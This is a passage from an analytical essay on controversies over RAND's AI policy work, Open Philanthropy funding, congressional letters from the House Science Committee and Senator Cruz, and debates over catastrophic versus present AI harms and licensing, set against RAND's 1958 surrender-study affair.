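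The recording is good evidence that employees raised the concern, but it doesn't show how many of RAND's 2,000 or so staff shared it. Whoever leaked it was probably unhappy with RAND and may not have been typical of the staff.

RAND maintained that the funding did not affect the substance of its recommendations, which answers a slightly different charge from the one the employees made. They could believe that no donor had ever influenced a report and still think that RAND was serving a movement, especially as Politico described both Matheny and Alstott as effective altruists.

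Bordelon was more concerned about Matheny and Alstott's links to a movement with ties to the leading AI companies than about their move from the White House to a think tank that stays close to government, which he did not find unusual. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy often asked for little beyond a focus on a certain area. But he said it had put so much money into Washington that policy experts who doubted the focus on extinction were reluctant to say so on the record, and that think tanks had begun to echo one another. This is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of the doubts that experts kept to themselves.

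The murder boards at early RAND tested the argument of a draft. They would not have settled a dispute like this one, because the employees of 2023 were asking why RAND had taken up the subject and who had funded the work.

### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, the same week Bordelon's story about the order appeared, six members of the House Science Committee sent a complaint to Laurie Locascio, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the AI Safety Institute. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023) lists the signers as the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas; its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren; and the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees.

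Their main complaint was about procedure. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST staff told the committee's staff on 2 November, three days after Biden signed the order, that the agency planned to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups. NIST had not announced a competition or published a notice of funding. It did not mention the plan at a public session on the new institute on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December. The members wrote three days later.

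They also criticised the research itself, writing that AI safety groups often disagree about basic definitions and "hide behind secrecy" or offer no evidence for their claims. They wanted NIST to hold these groups to the same standards as any other recipient of federal research money. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) describes the letter more mildly, as a request for details about how the institute would award money and oversee its use.

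The letter did not name either group. Politico identified RAND as one of them, citing two anonymous sources. One was an AI researcher, and the other worked on policy for a major technology company, which had its own interest in who helps the government test AI. The committee's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny that the letter was about RAND, and RAND did not answer questions about it. But the letter's footnotes cite a RAND report on AI and biological risks as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review, so the members clearly had RAND in mind.

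That report was probably an early account of the experiment by Mouton and his colleagues. If so, the committee chose an odd example of alarmism, because the final version, published a month later, was reassuring. The objection to the lack of peer review still applies, because reassuring results also need checking.

An anonymous policy professional quoted by Politico asked how RAND could take Open Philanthropy's money and still get government money for the same work. The lawmakers' complaints, as Politico reported them, were about competition, openness and evidence, and would have applied equally to a group with no wealthy donor. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, connected the two issues. She thought Congress was beginning to notice that groups could present political views in scientific language and so decide what the government measures.

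NIST replied that it was exploring ways to hold a competition and had made no decision. It does not seem to have announced a partnership with RAND afterwards. The letter may have stopped one, or NIST may have changed its plans for other reasons. Three of the signers, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, still supported the AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 they joined other members in asking for another $10 million to establish it, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024).

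NIST's employees had a similar dispute the following month. Citing anonymous sources, VentureBeat reported outrage among them over plans to appoint Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for his ties to effective altruism. They feared for the institute's objectivity, much as RAND's employees had feared for RAND's, and one source said that managers had rushed his hiring. Christiano got the job anyway. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that planned layoffs of probationary staff might prove fatal to the institute, since most of its employees were still on probation. The layoffs were part of general cuts to federal agencies and had nothing to do with RAND.

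### Senator Cruz's questions

In his first inquiry, in July 2024, Ted Cruz wrote to four federal agencies about staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, the White House had said in April that agencies had completed everything the AI executive order required of them so far, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz inferred that they must have relied on outsiders paid by someone else. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that he asked the agencies for information about anyone they had brought in this way to carry out the order.

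This question was reasonable, because a senator can hardly find out who pays a temporary official without asking. But the inference behind it was weak, since existing employees could have done much of the work, especially as many of the tasks were reports and guidelines.

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September and gave RAND two weeks to answer. He asked for a detailed account of RAND's role in the order and the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on it or advised the government about it. He also asked whom RAND had hired from the government since the order, which of its people had received money from other organisations, and what federal contracts it had for work on AI or misinformation. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), he also asked for a list of RAND's meetings with federal employees from June to November 2023 and all the documents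 and research it had given the government since January 2021.

The list of meetings would have been the most useful of these, because it could have shown when RAND began advising on the order and which officials it dealt with. The request for all of RAND's documents was far too broad, because federal agencies are its main clients and some of its work for them is classified.

The letter, as the Senate Commerce Committee published it, mixes accurate facts about RAND with mistakes and campaign rhetoric.

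| Cruz's claim | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| RAND helped draft the order | True, and Matheny had told his own staff so |
| Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks | True |
| Matheny sits on Horizon's board | Probably true, since Cruz cites Horizon's website |
| Matheny sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nine months out of date |
| Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND, connects it to OpenAI | True that she had been on OpenAI's board, but she had fallen out with the company |
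| Open Philanthropy is the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI | False, since most of its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna |
| The order lets the government decide what Americans can see and share | Political assertion |

The $16 million combines the April gift with the one that Open Philanthropy lists for October. McCauley is a poor example of RAND serving OpenAI's interests, because she had voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and left the board when he returned. Cruz's own footnote cites an article about former board members warning against letting AI companies govern themselves. The Horizon seat is more relevant, because if Matheny helped oversee an organisation that placed fellows at RAND and in Congress, with money from a donor that also gave to RAND, then RAND and Horizon were not fully separate.

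Much of the letter is about censorship. Cruz points to a 2023 RAND report on the metaverse, two Department of Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation, and an April 2024 paper that suggested rules for how AI platforms moderate content. These documents exist, and a critic of content moderation could fairly object to some of the proposals, but a contract to study misinformation is not censorship. Section 4 of the order asked for guidance on labelling AI-generated content, which touches on speech, but it gave no agency the power to decide what people may read. Open Philanthropy had no part in the contracts, which the department paid for with public money.

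Cruz was the senior Republican on a committee with a Democratic majority, so he could ask RAND for documents but could not by himself compel it to hand them over. If RAND replied, neither side seems to have published the answer. Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025, which gave him much more power to demand the documents, but he does not appear to have pursued the matter in public.

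### Criticism of the funded groups in 2025 and 2026

In late 2024 Cruz also asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations had broken the law by trying to influence American AI policy without registering as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* singles out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that had lobbied officials and co-hosted a conference in San Francisco. According to FedScoop, Cruz thought the centre seemed focused on left-wing social policy.

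As chairman, Cruz then investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, which had received federal grants to help agencies with the "equitable use of AI", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. The forum worked on fairness and privacy, which Raji accuses the catastrophe-focused groups of neglecting. Cruz opposed organisations that had helped the Biden administration or wanted more regulation of AI, whether they focused on catastrophe or on other dangers.

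In September 2025 Fox News quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official who accused Matheny of deliberately placing people with his "AI-doomerism worldview" in government. The official cited as evidence a speech Matheny gave to an effective altruism forum in 2017, when he ran IARPA. Matheny told the audience that there was "low-hanging fruit" for effective altruists in government jobs, that even fairly junior officials could have great influence, and that contractors and think tanks offered another way to affect policy.

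The speech is good evidence of what Matheny hoped for, and it gives his critics a stronger case than grant records alone. He later founded CSET, which Open Philanthropy hoped would supply people to government, and he brought Buchanan into the White House. But he described this path openly, and there is nothing sinister about urging people with a cause to take public jobs. "Infiltrate" was the official's word. RAND replied that Matheny wanted a wide range of views in public policy and encouraged talented young people to enter public service. It also said that it did not approach AI through the lens of "existential threat".

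The Trump administration seems to have quarreled more with Anthropic than with the think tanks. Fox News mentions clashes between the administration and Anthropic over AI policy and says the company has ties to effective altruism. The Washington Examiner returned to Matheny and Buchanan in April 2026 with new documents, but these were personnel records from the Biden years and concerned events four or five years old.

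By then critics of private influence also worried about businessmen who did not need to fund a think tank to reach the president. The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) complains that Trump had filled his council of science advisers with billionaires and people from large technology and cryptocurrency companies, leaving room for only one scientist. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, co-chaired the council. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played a key role in lobbying Trump against signing an AI order that May.

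### Whether catastrophe displaced present harms

Some academic critics make a more serious argument against the donor's influence. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Raji says the focus on speculative dangers is "almost like a caricature" of what people experience and will lead to fundamentally inappropriate policies. She worries that bias, privacy, misinformation and copyright are being neglected. Venkatasubramanian asks how likely the catastrophes are and how anyone knows.

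RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that the foundation also funded people who did not particularly share its concerns. CSET pointed out that some of its researchers emphasised the harms AI was already doing.

Hiday is right about analysts, because RAND can employ one person to study viruses and another to study schools. But Venkatasubramanian's concern was about Congress. It has limited time for hearings and few staff who understand the technology, so a hearing on pathogens takes the place of one on biased hiring software.

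Still, the government's later actions do not fit the prediction very well. Biden's order covered civil rights, privacy and jobs as well as frontier models. The AI Safety Institute's consortium at NIST also worked on fairness. A bipartisan House report produced 66 findings and 89 recommendations, and the House Science Committee (2026) cites more computing power for researchers, AI education in schools and better evaluations as examples. Better evaluations might interest someone worried about catastrophe, but the other two are ordinary science and education policy.

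Congress has not passed the licensing system that Alstott and others wanted. It did pass the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes. Such deepfakes are among the most immediate harms AI causes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* presents the act as the kind of targeted law Cruz prefers to broad regulation, and Steidler, in *AI Values Take Center Stage in Senate Hearing, Sen. Cruz Announcement*, credits him with helping to pass it.

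Politics has probably done more than competition from RAND to hold back rules on present harms. Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law before anyone in Washington was funding AI fellows. Trump revoked Biden's whole order, ending the parts on civil rights along with those on catastrophe. Raji could reply that one law about images does little for someone rejected for a job because of a faulty algorithm, and that Congress might have done more if it had heard less about extinction.

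RAND's work also covers more than Raji's criticism suggests. Fox News quotes a 2025 warning from RAND that people who turn to chatbots for mental health support are using "pseudo-therapists at an unprecedented scale". Cruz's letter attacks RAND partly for studying misinformation, which is one of the present harms on Raji's list and the kind of subject other critics said RAND was neglecting. Neither example shows that the donor's money went to such work, and RAND's studies of AI risk have mostly been about catastrophe.

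### Whether regulation favours the largest companies

Raji also objected that a licensing system would entrench companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, since only a few could afford to comply. Levine argued that rules for frontier models would instead help start-ups and independent researchers whose systems were less dangerous, because only the richest companies would bear the costs.

Levine and Raji are talking about different competitors. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, and applies only to very large models. It would add only half a percent to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion on training, but 10 percent to those of a challenger trying to reach the frontier for $50 million. A start-up that builds a small model would pay nothing. Levine is right about the start-up and Raji about the challenger, which is the competitor a leading company has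 most reason to fear.

The 2023 order was a poor way to protect anyone from competition, because it required reports rather than licences and probably covered no general-purpose model that existed at the time.

The companies were divided over licensing. Anthropic's Jack Clark said it "looks like picking winners", although Anthropic was likely to be one of them. In 2026, when the White House was considering approval before release, the advocacy group Encode described a minor panic in parts of the industry. Zuckerberg lobbied against that year's order, even though Meta can afford as much legal help as any company. Large companies evidently don't all think regulation helps them, though they might favor it more if they could write the rules.

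The best evidence for Raji's view comes from the confidential framework that the Trump administration agreed with the leading companies in August 2026. Smaller laboratories complained that they could not see the rules. A company that helped negotiate an unpublished standard has an advantage over one that has to guess its contents. Open Philanthropy's grantees have no known part in that framework, so regulation can favour large companies without philanthropists' involvement.

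Some critics go further and treat the talk of extinction as a deliberate distraction from rules on privacy and copyright that would cost the companies money. Bordelon asked many people about this theory, and he told Schreckinger that even critics thought most of those involved were true believers. He also noted that venture capitalists such as Andreessen Horowitz were backing a well-funded opposing group, which expected AI to be transformative and good and wanted the government to leave it alone. Researchers who expected AI to develop in fits and starts, like most technologies, had no comparable patron. If donors distorted the debate, the main effect may have been to put these researchers at a disadvantage, since both funded sides expected AI to be transformative.

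### The surrender study of 1958

Senators had already attacked RAND over *Strategic Surrender*, its study of past surrenders. According to Prasad and Schneider, these senators were not particularly interested in what the study found. Those who hoped to run for president, such as Stuart Symington of Missouri, used it to argue that the Eisenhower administration was weak on defense. Few senators could risk voting in favour of studying surrender, which helps explain the 88 to 2 vote against such studies.

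The study's subject gave senators a way to attack the president. RAND's Air Force funding was hardly an issue, since nobody suspected the Air Force of wanting to surrender. The analysts' access mattered only because it let senators present an academic history as something the administration might act on.

Cruz's letter resembles the 1958 affair more closely than the House letter does. He wrote less than two months before a presidential election and repeatedly called Vice President Harris the "AI Czar". Like Symington, he used RAND's research to attack an administration. But RAND had done more to attract attention than it had in 1958. It had helped to write an executive order and had taken millions of dollars from a donor with known views on the subject. The House members complained more narrowly about how RAND might get federal money and whether its research was good enough. RAND's own employees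 were the most directly troubled by the donor.

The 1958 vote affected RAND because its money came from the government. Prasad and Schneider write that RAND's managers saw the deliberate misreading of one study as a threat to future funding, and had to start considering domestic politics when they chose what to publish. If Congress now forbade federal spending on studies of human extinction, Coefficient Giving could pay for them instead. Private money can protect unpopular research from a panicky vote, but it also gives elected politicians less say over which dangers RAND brings to the government's attention. They could still punish RAND through its federal contracts.
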